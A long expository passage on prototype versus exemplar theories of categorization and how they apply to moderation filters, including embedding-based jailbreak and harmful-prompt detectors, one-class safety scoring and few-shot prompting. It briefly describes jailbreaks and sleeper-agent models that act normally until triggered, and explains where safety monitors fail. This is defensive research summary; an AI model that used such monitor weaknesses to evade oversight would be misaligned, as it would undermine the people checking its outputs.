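The exemplar model, with c set to 1, compares it with all four messages:

S_flag = exp(−1) + exp(−7) ≈ 0.368 + 0.001 = 0.369

S_allow = exp(−2) + exp(−3) ≈ 0.135 + 0.050 = 0.185

P(flag) = 0.369 / (0.369 + 0.185) ≈ 0.67

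The exemplar model is therefore more likely to flag the message than to allow it, almost entirely because of its resemblance to the message at 1, though one more allowed message close to 2 could reverse the result. Applying both models to the labeled messages shows how badly the averages represent them:

| Score | Marketplace's label | Prototype model | Exemplar model's probability of flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
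| 1 | Flag | Allow | 0.94 |
| 2 | None yet | Allow | 0.67 |
| 4 | Allow | Allow | 0.04 |
| 5 | Allow | Flag | 0.03 |
| 9 | Flag | Flag | 0.98 |

The prototype model misclassifies two of its four training messages. It flags everything above 4.75 and allows everything below, because two prototypes on a single scale can produce only a single cutoff. The exemplar model favors flagging below about 2.35 and above about 7.15. The allowed messages lie between the two flagged ones, so the flagged category isn't convex on this scale, and its average falls where no unwanted message has appeared.

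A designer who wanted to keep prototypes could use two for the flagged category, one for evasive lures and one for blatant ones, or could change the scale. If the moderator rated how hard the sender pushes for an arrangement outside the site, both flagged messages would score high and both allowed ones would score low, so the averages would work well. The problem therefore comes from combining an average with a poorly chosen feature. Exemplar models are more sensitive to labeling mistakes. If the message at 1 were mislabeled, the model would repeat the mistake for every message near it, while the same mistake would barely move the average of a large category.

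People seem to start by assuming, much as the prototype model does, that a category has a single cluster. Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak (1986), in *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure*, taught people categories whose members clustered around either one value or several. People learned the single-cluster categories faster, and those learning a category with several clusters responded early on as if it had only one. A new moderator who saw the flagged messages at 1 and 9 might therefore assume at first that the marketplace also objects to messages at 4 and 5.

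### Experiments that separated the theories

Both theories make the same predictions for many categories. A prototype usually has many similar exemplars in its own category and few in others, so an exemplar model also predicts that people will classify it well. The exemplar model can also account for forgetting. As memories fade and become harder to tell apart, a trained item loses its advantage over new items, which came from closely matching its own stored copy. To distinguish the theories, an experimenter needs an item that is close to the prototype but also close to members of the wrong category.

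Medin and Schaffer built such a case with cards showing geometric figures that varied in color, shape, size and number. Each feature had two values, written here as 1 and 0. Category A contained the cards 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The prototype of A is 1111. Card 1110 matches it on three features and card 1010 on only two, so a prototype model predicts that 1110 will be at least as easy to learn as 1010, whatever weights the features have.

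The exemplar model predicts the opposite. Card 1010 differs by one feature from two other cards in A and from none in B, while card 1110 differs by one feature from one other card in A and from two in B. If every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.15, close to the values Medin and Schaffer estimated from their data, the probability of a correct answer is 0.95 for 1010 and 0.80 for 1110.

The experimenters showed the nine cards to 32 volunteers up to 16 times, telling them after each answer whether it was right. They made more errors on card 1110 (4.9 on average) than on card 1010 (3.3), as the exemplar model predicted. On a later test without feedback, the volunteers classified the two cards correctly 78% and 88% of the time, but the difference in their confidence-weighted answers was not statistically significant.

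Another 32 volunteers learned categories with the same structure, using line-drawn faces that differed in features such as nose length and eye height. Some of the best evidence for prototypes had come from experiments with faces like these. The errors again favored the exemplar model, 5.5 to 4.2, but the difference was reliable only among the 14 volunteers who mastered the task. All 14 also answered faster on the face farther from the prototype.

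The reversal between those two items is the strongest evidence here. When Medin and Schaffer compared how well each model ranked all the cards by errors in learning, the correlations were 0.99 for the context model and 0.81 for a general class of models, including the prototype model, that add up evidence from separate features. But on the later test they were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.79. A designer whose categories contain no awkward cases like card 1110 might see little difference between the two methods.

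### The dispute over early learning

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, objected that the design of such experiments favors exemplar theories. The categories are small, often with about four members, and they overlap a good deal. People see the same few items many times, and researchers usually analyze only the answers given at the end of training. By then, people may have memorized each item's label.

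Smith and Minda therefore tracked learning from the start, using larger categories that differed more clearly. In their first experiment, 32 students sorted 14 six-letter nonsense words, such as "gafuzi" and "wysero", into two groups of seven over 392 trials. In one version, each group included an exception that shared five of its six letters with the other group's prototype. A student who relied on prototypes would get both exceptions wrong. Smith and Minda fitted both models to each student's answers in blocks of 56 trials and measured the error of each fit as the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual answers.

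In the version with exceptions, the prototype model fitted the first three blocks better, with an average error of 0.49 compared with 0.54 for the exemplar model. Late in training, the two models fitted about equally well. The second experiment, with 32 more students, extended training to 560 trials. The prototype model again fitted better early on, with an error of 0.47 compared with 0.56, but in the last three blocks the exemplar model fitted much better, with an error of 0.30 compared with 0.65. In the version without exceptions, the exemplar model also fitted better by the end of training, but the prototype model's early advantage was significant only in the first experiment.

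The early differences look small, so Smith and Minda simulated 500 learners who used only prototypes and fitted both the prototype and exemplar models to their answers. The prototype model fit better by 0.07. Among the real students in the first experiment, it fit better by an average of 0.065, about as large an advantage as one could expect if they had all used prototypes. Smith and Minda concluded that people usually begin with prototypes and move toward remembering exemplars.

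Supporters of exemplar theory thought a single method could explain both stages. Nosofsky and Johansen argued that similarity depends on context, because people shift their attention between features and become more sensitive to differences as they learn. In the payment example, lowering c from 1 to 0.1 reduces the probability of flagging the new message from 0.67 to 0.47, so the exemplar model gives the same answer as the prototype model, though narrowly. Raising c to 3 increases the probability to 0.95. A learner whose sensitivity grew with practice could therefore appear to switch methods without doing so. Smith and Minda found that sensitivity rose steadily during training, but the exemplar model still did worse early on, even though they had let c and the attention weights take their best-fitting values in each block.

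In a more direct reply in 2002, Nosofsky and Safa Zaki noted that the exemplar formula combines an assumption about what people store with one about how they turn similarity into an answer. Someone whose evidence favors flagging by two to one might flag every time, instead of two times in three. Nosofsky and Zaki represented this by raising each category's total similarity to a power. With a power of 2, the probability of flagging the new message rises from 0.67 to 0.80. This version of the exemplar model accounted for Smith and Minda's results and predicted answers to new items better than the prototype models did. In 2007, Zaki and Nosofsky showed, with patterns of dots, that people keep learning from the test items, so some of people's apparent preference for prototypes may come from the test.

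The reply defends exemplar theory convincingly, although adding an adjustable parameter to a model never worsens its best fit. The reply doesn't show that people never form averages. Both sides' results are consistent with the claim that people who have seen a category only a few times behave roughly as if they had averaged it, and learn its exceptions with practice. A designer choosing software can test both methods on labeled cases without settling what people store.

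### People who have the rule

Some specifications include a rule, so it matters whether people who know a rule still compare cases. Scott Allen and Lee Brooks tested this in 1991. *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006) describes the design. People learned to sort drawings of imaginary animals using a rule that was always correct. An animal was a "Builder" if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Otherwise it was a "Digger". People practiced on eight animals and then sorted eight new ones, each identical to a practice animal except for its spots.

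Changing the spots changed the correct category for half of the new animals. For example, a six-legged animal with a round body is a Digger without spots but a Builder with them. People were slower or less accurate on new animals that looked like a practice animal from the other category. If they had used only the rule, this resemblance shouldn't have mattered.

Thibaut and Gelaes identified two other possible explanations. Animals with all three features, or none, are especially easy to classify, and they were always among the animals whose answer had not changed. People who checked the features in the order the rule listed them could also classify those animals after two checks, while the animals whose answer had changed always required a third. When Thibaut and Gelaes controlled for both with 24 students, the effect disappeared. The students made errors on 10% of the misleading animals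 and 6% of the others, a difference well within chance.

In a second experiment, the new animals differed from the old ones in body shape instead of spots. Ten other students saw the pictures for 300 milliseconds, and 76% of the time they judged the animal with the changed body to be closer to the original than the one with changed spots. With these closer matches, the effect returned. Twenty students got 45% of the misleading animals wrong and only 3% of the others, even though they had the rule on paper in front of them throughout. So similarity to past cases can override a sufficient rule, but perhaps only when the resemblance is very close.

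This effect may not carry over fully to text. Allen and Brooks did not find it when they replaced the drawings with written lists of features. Thibaut and Gelaes suggest that this is because printed words look much alike, whereas each drawing had its own distinctive legs or spots. In another experiment, they found the effect even after taking the drawings apart and scattering the pieces around the screen, so it does not require a familiar whole. Scam messages often reuse distinctive phrases and layouts, which might have a similar effect. A moderator who has just flagged "Wire me the deposit tonight and I'll take 10% off the rent" might hesitate over "Pay the deposit on the booking page tonight and I'll take 10% off the rent", which the rule allows.

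Most real rules also leave more room for such influence than the rule for Builders did. Brooks and Hannah (2006), in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, point out that the rules experts and ordinary people use often lack precise terms or a clear procedure. In five experiments, familiar-looking features affected people's classifications more than unfamiliar-looking ones that satisfied the rule equally well, whether people worked out the rule themselves or were given it at the start. Brooks and Hannah think such rules mainly direct a learner's attention to what is worth noticing. If so, the first few fees a moderator sees under a rule about "compulsory" payments will influence what the moderator later counts as compulsory.

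### Is similarity a good basis for judging wrongdoing?

Both theories assume that cases belong together because they are similar. *Respects for Similarity* examines the charge that similarity is too flexible to explain anything. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so calling them similar is informative only if we say in what respects. The paper argues that comparing two things helps determine which respects matter. In the generalized context model, the attention weights determine this, and as the example of the cleaner's message showed, they can decide how a case is sorted.

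Lance Rips raised a different problem in 1989. He asked people about a circular object about three inches across, between the sizes of a quarter and a pizza. On average, they judged it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. Neither an average nor a set of remembered coins and pizzas easily explains the second judgment, because the object is closer in size to the coins. People used their knowledge of how much each kind of thing can vary. Pizzas come in many sizes, while the US Mint makes every quarter the same size.

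Edward Smith and Steven Sloman later reproduced Rips's result only when they asked people to think aloud, which may encourage reasoning from rules. When the description included a detail typical of quarters, such as a silver color, people again classified by similarity. A quick judgment from a detailed description may rely on similarity even when a slower one would not.

Many fraud cases are like the quarter. Suppose a host sends a payment link whose address differs by one letter from that of the marketplace's own checkout. The message closely resembles thousands of legitimate ones because its author designed it to, but a legitimate checkout address, like a quarter, allows no variation. An exemplar model could learn to give the exact address a very large weight, but a handful of labeled messages might not be enough to teach it this, whereas a rule can list the permitted address.

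Categories of wrongdoing have typical and borderline members. In 1981 Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked people to what degree the statements in a set of short stories were lies. People rated a statement as more of a lie when more of three elements were present: the statement was false, the speaker believed it was false, and the speaker meant to deceive. The speaker's belief mattered most and falsity least. This supports prototype theory in one respect, since people treated lying as a matter of degree. However, two of the three elements concern the speaker's mind, so of two messages with identical wording, one could be more of a lie than the other. A system that compares only the wording can't detect that difference.

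Lawrence Barsalou's work in the 1980s suggests a further difficulty. He studied goal-derived categories, which people form for a purpose, such as "foods to eat on a diet". He found that closeness to the average helped predict which members people considered typical in ordinary categories such as birds and furniture, but not in goal-derived ones. In goal-derived categories, the most typical members were those closest to an ideal and those that people often encountered as members. The ideal diet food, for example, has as few calories as possible rather than the average number for diet foods.

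Much unwanted behavior seems to belong to goal-derived categories. The marketplace objects to lures because they cost tenants money, so the worst lure is one that takes the largest sum from a tenant who suspects nothing. The average flagged message is probably much clumsier, because tenants notice and report the clumsy ones. If a system scores messages by how close they are to the average, the most harmful message may get a low score. Comparison with stored exemplars can fail in the same way. A filter that stores requests for $200, $300 and $400 and flags any request within $100 of one of them would allow a request for $5,000. Also storing allowed requests for $20 and $40, and assigning each new request to the closer group, would avoid this particular error, since $5,000 is closer to $400 than to $40.

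Other unwanted behavior is partly a matter of convention. A cleaner who collects a mandatory $60 fee in cash breaks the requirement that such fees go through the checkout, but doesn't defraud anyone. Clickbait is probably more like furniture, with overlapping features and no obvious extreme. So "unwanted behavior" as a whole probably doesn't have the structure of any one kind of category. Barsalou's participants also had an advantage over a system that receives only labels, because they knew that the purpose of a diet was to lose weight and could therefore rank a food they had never seen on any list. Someone who saw only celery, lettuce and cucumber marked "good" might conclude that the category was green vegetables.

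## Filters that measure distance to stored examples

A filter that compares embeddings first embeds the labeled examples. It then either averages them into one point per category, as in prototype theory, or stores every point, as in exemplar theory. It scores each new message by how close its embedding is to those points and applies a threshold to the score.

Many filters use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when each is treated as an arrow. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose "Send the bond by bank transfer before midnight" has a similarity of 0.8 to the marketplace's flagged message 1, which asks for a wired deposit, and 0.5 to its allowed message 3, which asks for payment through the booking page. A filter that stores only flagged messages needs a cutoff to determine whether 0.8 is high enough to flag the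 new message. If it also stores allowed messages, it can compare the 0.8 with the 0.5.

### Averages and neighbors

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, gave a simple formula for the averaging method. If f(x) is the embedding of x, d is a distance, and category k has n_k labeled examples, then:

c_k = (1/n_k) × the sum of f(x_i) over the examples of category k

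P(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), c_k)) / the sum of exp(−d(f(x), c_j)) over all categories j

The first line computes a prototype, and the second gives the highest probability to the category with the nearest prototype. This is the psychologists' prototype model with embeddings in place of hand-picked features. The exemplar model sums an exponential for every stored example in a category, whereas a prototypical network computes a single exponential for their average. If each category has only one example, the average is that example and the two calculations agree.

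Snell and colleagues use squared straight-line distance, which makes the boundary between two categories flat. For an embedding z, the difference between its squared distances to the two prototypes is:

d(z, c_allow) − d(z, c_flag) = 2 z · (c_flag − c_allow) + a constant

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers position by position and adding up the results. The filter therefore ranks messages only by how far each one lies along the line from the allowed average to the flagged average. A flat boundary can't separate a category from one that surrounds it, but Snell and colleagues suggest that the network computing the embedding can learn to rearrange the points so that a flat boundary is enough.

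During training, the program repeatedly picks some categories, averages a few examples of each, and adjusts the network so that other examples land near their own category's average. In a test on photographs from five unfamiliar categories, with five labeled photographs of each, the method was right 68.2% of the time. Matching networks, an earlier method that compares a new photograph with every stored one, scored 51.1%. Averaging probably explains only part of this gap, because the newer method also led by 49.4% to 43.4% with one photograph per category, where there is nothing to average. The choice of distance and the training must also have helped. Five photographs were enough only because the network had already trained on 64 other categories with 600 photographs each.

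An average also discards information about how much a category varies. People used that information to tell the pizza from the quarter. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* measures Mahalanobis distance to safe and unsafe prototypes, which retains some of this information by giving less weight to differences in directions where the known examples vary a lot.

### Filters that keep every example

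TikTok uses nearest-neighbor comparison to catch new trends before it has trained a classifier on them. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company selects "seed" videos from a trend and scores each new video by its highest similarity to any seed. Different thresholds trigger different actions, such as sending the video to a moderator or restricting it. The system also monitors how many retrieved videos are actually unwanted, and replaces seeds or adjusts thresholds accordingly.

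Liang and colleagues tested the system on 25 trends, using 5% of each trend's videos as seeds. They measured ranking quality with ROC-AUC, the probability that a random unwanted item scores higher than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The seed-based system scored 0.996, compared with 0.853 for a conventional classifier. On three live trends, the system found at least 95% of the videos and the classifier found less than 3%. The classifier had not been trained on these trends, so the comparison mainly shows the advantage of adding examples immediately. TikTok can handle a new trend this way within a day, while updating a classifier takes about five days.

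Two details make the result less surprising. The acceptable videos in the 25-trend test were a random sample, so few of them are likely to have closely resembled the unwanted ones. The embedding model had also trained on 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed labels. It had learned to place videos with the same kind of risk close together, so the seeds only had to show where the new trend was in the embedding space.

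A filter can also store both allowed and rejected examples and score a new prompt by the ones nearest to it. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) uses 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. It finds the 13 nearest to the new prompt and weights each by 1 divided by its distance. The risk score is the rejected prompts' share of the total weight. With only three neighbors, for example, a rejected prompt at distance 0.2 and allowed prompts at 0.4 and 0.5 would have weights of 5, 2.5 and 2, giving a risk score of 5/9.5, or about 0.53. The filter calculates one score from hidden states, the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a prompt, and another from ordinary sentence embeddings, then combines the two.

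Stored examples can introduce an unintended condition, such as length. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) gave this filter stored prompts of no more than 256 tokens (words or parts of words). When the filter ranked harmful prompts by hidden states, its AUC averaged 0.742 on short prompts but only 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. Hidden states change with text length, so the filter was partly measuring length. Switching to long stored examples for long prompts raised the AUC to 0.722, and scoring the text at intervals of 256 tokens raised it to 0.828. A designer who picks short examples because they are easy to read may therefore make the filter much worse on long messages.

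Embeddings also fail to capture some distinctions. Ronchetti tested whether the filter could detect answers that a source passage did not support. Sentence embeddings gave an AUC of roughly 0.46 to 0.56 at every text length, even when the whole text fitted. Hidden states from a language model instructed to check the answer gave an AUC above 0.99 on short texts. The fraudster's payment link with one wrong letter would probably cause the same problem, because storing more examples can't separate two links with nearly identical embeddings.

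*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) compared voting by the five nearest neighbors with six trained classifiers that used the same embeddings. Of the prompts the neighbor vote flagged, 96.3% were harmful, the highest share among the seven methods. But it caught only 86.0% of harmful prompts, while the trained classifiers caught between 92.5% and 95.9%. The shared threshold of 0.25 may explain part of this gap. If the five votes count equally, one harmful neighbor gives a score of 0.2, so the filter needs two to flag a prompt. The neighbor vote also had the lowest AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, at 0.969 compared with 0.977 to 0.990.

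Keeping the examples makes a filter easier to inspect. *Novel Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Development Based on the Nearest Neighbor Method* (2025) points out that a designer can justify a decision by showing the nearest cases. However, someone has to maintain the collection. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content moderation system that uses a library of cases, and reports that the system's performance depends on the library's accuracy, coverage, balance and freshness.

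### Several prototypes for each category

A filter can store more than one average without storing every example. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, do this for harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They sort the harmful examples into 4 to 12 clusters, average each cluster, and do the same with the benign examples. The marketplace could similarly use one prototype for evasive lures and another for blatant ones.

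For a new input, d_h is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) to the nearest harmful prototype, and d_b is the distance to the nearest benign one. The score is:

P(harmful) = exp(−d_h/T) / [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)]

The temperature T controls how sharply the score changes with the difference between d_h and d_b. If d_h is 0.2 and d_b is 0.5, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raises the score from 0.57 to 0.95. Qiu and Li choose the temperature and the threshold using separate labeled examples.

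Before computing any averages, they adapt the embedding model to the task. They train it on pairs of examples, so that two harmful texts or two benign texts move closer together and a harmful and a benign text move apart. They then compare the prototypes with a simple classifier trained on the same adapted embeddings:

| Dataset | Prototypes, original embedding | Prototypes, adapted embedding | Trained classifier, adapted embedding | Labels used by prototypes | Labels used by classifier |
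|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 79.3% | 94.1% | 94.4% | 15,846 | 51,846 |
| WildJailbreak | 78.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 11,994 | 47,994 |
| BeaverTailsQA | 71.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% | 15,846 | 51,846 |
| TomGibbs | 71.8% | 89.7% | 95.3% | 1,488 | 4,368 |

Adapting the embedding raised the prototypes' accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points. On the first three datasets, the adapted prototypes came within 2 points of the classifier. On TomGibbs, they were more than 5 points behind, although their AUC was slightly higher, which suggests that the choice of threshold may explain some of the gap.

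The prototypes used 65.9% to 75.0% fewer labels, but they still needed between about 1,500 and 16,000, far more than a handful. The reduction also depends on the design of the experiment, because the classifier had its own training set in addition to the labels used to adapt the embedding. Qiu and Li did not test a classifier trained only on the examples that produced the prototypes, and such a classifier might have done just as well.

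The adaptation also works much better on one dataset than on others. Prototypes and embeddings developed on WildGuardMix fell from 94.1% to 68.5% accuracy on BeaverTailsQA. Across all 12 combinations of source and target, the prototypes averaged 71.9% and the classifier 70.3%. The prototypes flagged fewer benign inputs than the classifier (32.6% versus 47.3%) but missed more harmful ones (26.1% versus 16.7%).

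### Why safe examples alone are not enough

Harmful examples can be sensitive, incomplete or expensive to collect. A filter can avoid needing them by averaging only safe examples and flagging anything too dissimilar to the average. Learning from a single category like this is called one-class detection. Shahin Zanbaghi and colleagues proposed this kind of score in 2025 to detect sleeper agents, models that behave normally until they meet a trigger. Such a score doesn't have to identify a category exactly, as the learners in Gold's theorem do, but it can still fail to rank safe messages above unsafe ones.

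Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and the marketplace's safe messages are about either keys, at (0.5, 0.87), or parking, at (0.5, −0.87). With equally many of each, their average is (0.5, 0). Both kinds of message have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to this average. A bland scam that mentions a little of everything might lie at (0.98, 0.17), with a similarity of about 0.98, so the filter would rate it as safer than every safe message.

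*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) proves that safe examples alone cannot rule this out. When every embedding is scaled to length 1, the average of the safe embeddings has length *a*, which is less than 1 unless they all point the same way. Their mean similarity to that average is also *a*. In the example, both are 0.5.

Now suppose a is 0.8, and every unsafe message points either exactly along the safe average (similarity 1) or exactly opposite (similarity −1). If 75% point along it, their mean similarity is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so unsafe messages score lower than safe ones on average. If 95% do, their mean is 0.9, so they score higher. The safe messages are the same in both cases, so the designer can't tell which case is real from safe messages alone, however many there are. These unsafe messages are artificial, but the proof only requires that both cases be possible.

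Unsafe examples solve the problem by providing a reference. The filter scores each message z by z · (μ_s − μ_u), where μ_s is the average of the safe messages and μ_u is the average of the unsafe ones. The mean score of safe messages then exceeds that of unsafe ones by the squared length of μ_s − μ_u, which can't be negative, but the scores of individual messages can still overlap. In the two-number example, the scam now scores below both safe messages. A prototypical network with squared distance uses the same direction, μ_s − μ_u.

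### How large the problem is in practice

Kadadekar measured the effect on language models' responses, using four embedding models. Human annotators had labeled two of the datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. For these, Kadadekar compared safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts to keep the topic constant. A jury of language models had labeled the third dataset, Aegis 2.0, and its responses were not matched by prompt. The table gives the AUC for each score, which here is the probability that a safe response ranks above an unsafe one. Ranges cover the four embedding models.

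| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to safe average | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of response | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the human-labeled data, similarity to the safe average scored 0.457 to 0.545, close to chance, and subtracting the unsafe average raised this to 0.588 to 0.738. On Aegis, the safe average ranked responses backward. A designer could reverse the score, but would need unsafe examples to know to do so. The safe and unsafe averages pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.825 to 0.999, probably because both mostly reflected what all the responses had in common.

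Even with the reference, these scores would make poor filters because they would reject most safe responses. Kadadekar set thresholds intended to let through 5% of unsafe responses. At those thresholds, the score with the reference accepted 15% to 26% of safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 4% to 6% for the safe average alone, and at most 9.5% on BeaverTails.

Matching the prompts greatly affects such measurements. If most unsafe responses in a dataset follow questions about weapons, a filter can rank responses well by recognizing the topic, without detecting anything unsafe in the answers. Kadadekar tested this by scoring the prompts alone. On the full datasets, the prompts gave an AUC of 0.679 to 0.731 for BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 for PKU-SafeRLHF. After matching, the AUC fell to 0.522–0.548 for BeaverTails and exactly 0.5 for PKU-SafeRLHF, where both responses in each pair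 answer the same prompt. Prompts alone still gave 0.621 to 0.649 for Aegis, so the higher scores there may partly reflect topics. The same could be true of Qiu and Li's 80.5% on BeaverTailsQA, since they did not match the examples by question.

The reference required few unsafe labels. The AUC reached 0.571–0.612 on BeaverTails with 105 unsafe responses, 0.625–0.693 on PKU-SafeRLHF with 634, and 0.720–0.791 on Aegis with 80. These results approached those with all the unsafe training examples, though the safe average still came from the much larger training sets.

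Kadadekar also tried using unlabeled responses as the reference. If a fraction p of them are unsafe and the safe ones resemble the labeled safe examples, subtracting their average from the safe average leaves p × (μ_s − μ_u), where μ_s and μ_u are the safe and unsafe averages. This has the same direction as μ_s − μ_u but is shorter. When 57% of the unlabeled BeaverTails responses were unsafe, the AUC was 0.581 to 0.609. When only 5% were, it was 0.481 to 0.530. At 5%, the useful difference is one-twentieth of the distance between the safe and unsafe averages, while two samples of safe responses differed from each other by 0.6 to 1.4 times that distance. On a marketplace where almost all messages are honest, a few dozen confirmed scams would probably be more useful than a million unlabeled messages.

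### Other one-class methods

Kadadekar limits the conclusion to filters that measure cosine similarity to a single average. It doesn't cover one-class methods that estimate the distribution of safe examples, embedding models designed for safety, or trained classifiers. The experiments used only English responses and embedding models from two families.

*Trust The Typical* (2026) describes a method that learns the distribution of safe text and flags unusual inputs. It reports that the embeddings of 10,000 safe texts lie at similar distances from their average, roughly like points on the surface of a sphere. A text unusually close to the average could therefore be as suspicious as one unusually far away. In the two-number example, the safe messages are 0.87 from their average and the scam is 0.51 from it. A method that looked for typical distances could flag the scam, even though cosine similarity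 rated it safest.

This approach assumes that unsafe text is unusual. *Trust The Typical* argues that jailbreaks and similar attacks must deviate from natural language. That seems plausible for a prompt full of strange symbols, but a fraudster can copy the wording of an ordinary booking message and change only the account number.

Honest messages can also be unusual. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) recommends using one-class detectors alongside supervised ones, partly because legitimate inputs that differ from the safe training examples can cause false positives. If the marketplace built its safe collection from summer rentals, the filter might block messages from the first hosts to write about ski storage. Loosening the threshold would let those messages through, but it would also let through more scams.

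## Examples and written rules in a language model's instructions

A language model, unlike a filter that measures distance, can use the sentence "mandatory fees must go through the checkout". Its prompt can include that sentence, the marketplace's four labeled messages, or both, and the designer can change either by editing text. Experiments on such prompts show that adding examples can weaken the effect of a written definition, and vice versa.

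### Examples as evidence about the task

A language model works by predicting what text comes next, and after a list of labeled messages the likeliest continuation is another label. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed treating this prediction as inference about which task the examples come from. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, set out a version in which θ is a possible task, x_i is an example and y_i is its label:

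P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × the product of P(y_i | x_i, θ) over the examples

P(label | new message, examples) = the sum, over all tasks θ, of P(label | new message, θ) × P(θ | examples)

P(θ) is the task's weight before any examples, and it comes from training. The first line raises the weight of tasks that fit the labels, and the second takes the weighted average of all the tasks' answers.

Suppose only three policies are possible, and each produces the label it calls for 90% of the time. The model starts out favoring the simplest one:

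| Policy: flag payments that are... | Initial weight | Labels it fits | Weight after four examples | The cleaner's $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the checkout | 0.60 | 3 of 4 | 0.14 | Flag |
| Outside and compulsory | 0.20 | 4 of 4 | 0.43 | Flag |
| Outside and large | 0.20 | 4 of 4 | 0.43 | Allow |

Only the optional pool heating example distinguishes between the policies, and it counts against the first one by nine to one. This lowers the probability of flagging the cleaner's message from 0.74 to 0.56, although none of the examples mentions a cleaner. The examples don't distinguish between the other two, so the relative weight of those two policies still comes entirely from training.

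In this account, a written rule changes the initial weights. If the sentence about mandatory fees raised the initial weight of "outside and compulsory" to 0.8 and left 0.1 for each of the others, the same four examples would give a probability of 0.81. The account also suggests why unusual policies are hard to convey. A policy that starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 against its rival needs five examples that separate the two before it becomes the more probable of the two.

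The formula uses the probability of each label given the message, so it leaves out how the designer chose the messages. It therefore corresponds to weak sampling, in which three flagged wire transfers are no evidence that the category stops at wire transfers. The account also models only the answers, and does not require a language model to keep a list of tasks and calculate their weights.

### Labels and their order

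Early experiments cast doubt on whether the labels on examples mattered. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the labels in prompts with random ones and found that accuracy on many tasks fell only slightly. The examples still showed what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how to format an answer. That may be enough to identify a familiar task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Ignoring the labels would be a serious problem in a filter, because they specify which text is unwanted.

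Later work found that the result depended on the model. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reversed the labels in prompts, for example by marking positive reviews as negative. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers, but the largest ones tended to follow the reversed labels. Training models to follow instructions made them rely more on the ordinary meaning of the labels. A marketplace can therefore expect an unexpected label to have some effect on a large model, but may need more than one example to override what the model learned in training.

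The order of the examples also mattered. In 2021, Yao Lu and colleagues showed that rearranging the same examples could change a model's accuracy from nearly the best available to little better than guessing. An order that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another. That year, Tony Zhao and colleagues found that models were biased toward labels near the end of the prompt. The marketplace's table lists two flagged messages and then two allowed ones, so it could have biased such a model toward allowing messages. Zhao and colleagues reduced the bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", measuring its bias toward each label, and correcting for it. A simpler precaution is to alternate the labels, though this doesn't show how much bias remains.

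### Adding a definition to the examples

*Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026), a study at Delft University of Technology, varied examples and definitions together and alternated the labels in this way. The test set, HateCheck, contains 2,563 hateful and 1,165 non-hateful sentences. Many of the non-hateful ones are near misses, such as a sentence that denies hating a group.

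Three small language models, each with 2 to 3 billion weights, classified the sentences. The prompt contained no definition, HateCheck's definition, or a structured version that listed points such as which groups count as targets. It also contained either no examples or eight, four from each class. Bateni chose the eight at random, for variety, or for similarity to the sentence being classified. For variety, a program grouped the sentences in each class into four clusters and took the one nearest the center of each cluster.

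Bateni measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged cases that are unwanted and recall is the share of unwanted cases that the system flags. A filter that flagged every sentence in HateCheck would be right 69% of the time but have a macro F1 of 41%.

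The table gives the macro F1 without a definition and then with the authors' definition:

| Examples in the prompt | Gemma-2 | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 → 82.5 | 83.1 → 83.1 | 80.2 → 80.0 |
| Eight at random | 77.8 → 78.5 | 83.8 → 82.8 | 84.0 → 82.9 |
| Eight varied | 80.9 → 80.0 | 84.0 → 83.5 | 83.9 → 82.0 |
| Eight most similar | 87.7 → 84.1 | 91.2 → 91.0 | 94.3 → 93.3 |

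Only Gemma-2, the smallest model, clearly gained from the definition, and only when the prompt had no examples. Across both kinds of definition, there were 24 comparisons between prompts with and without a definition. Adding one significantly raised the score in 2, significantly lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 11. Most of the losses were small, and the largest was 4.2 points.

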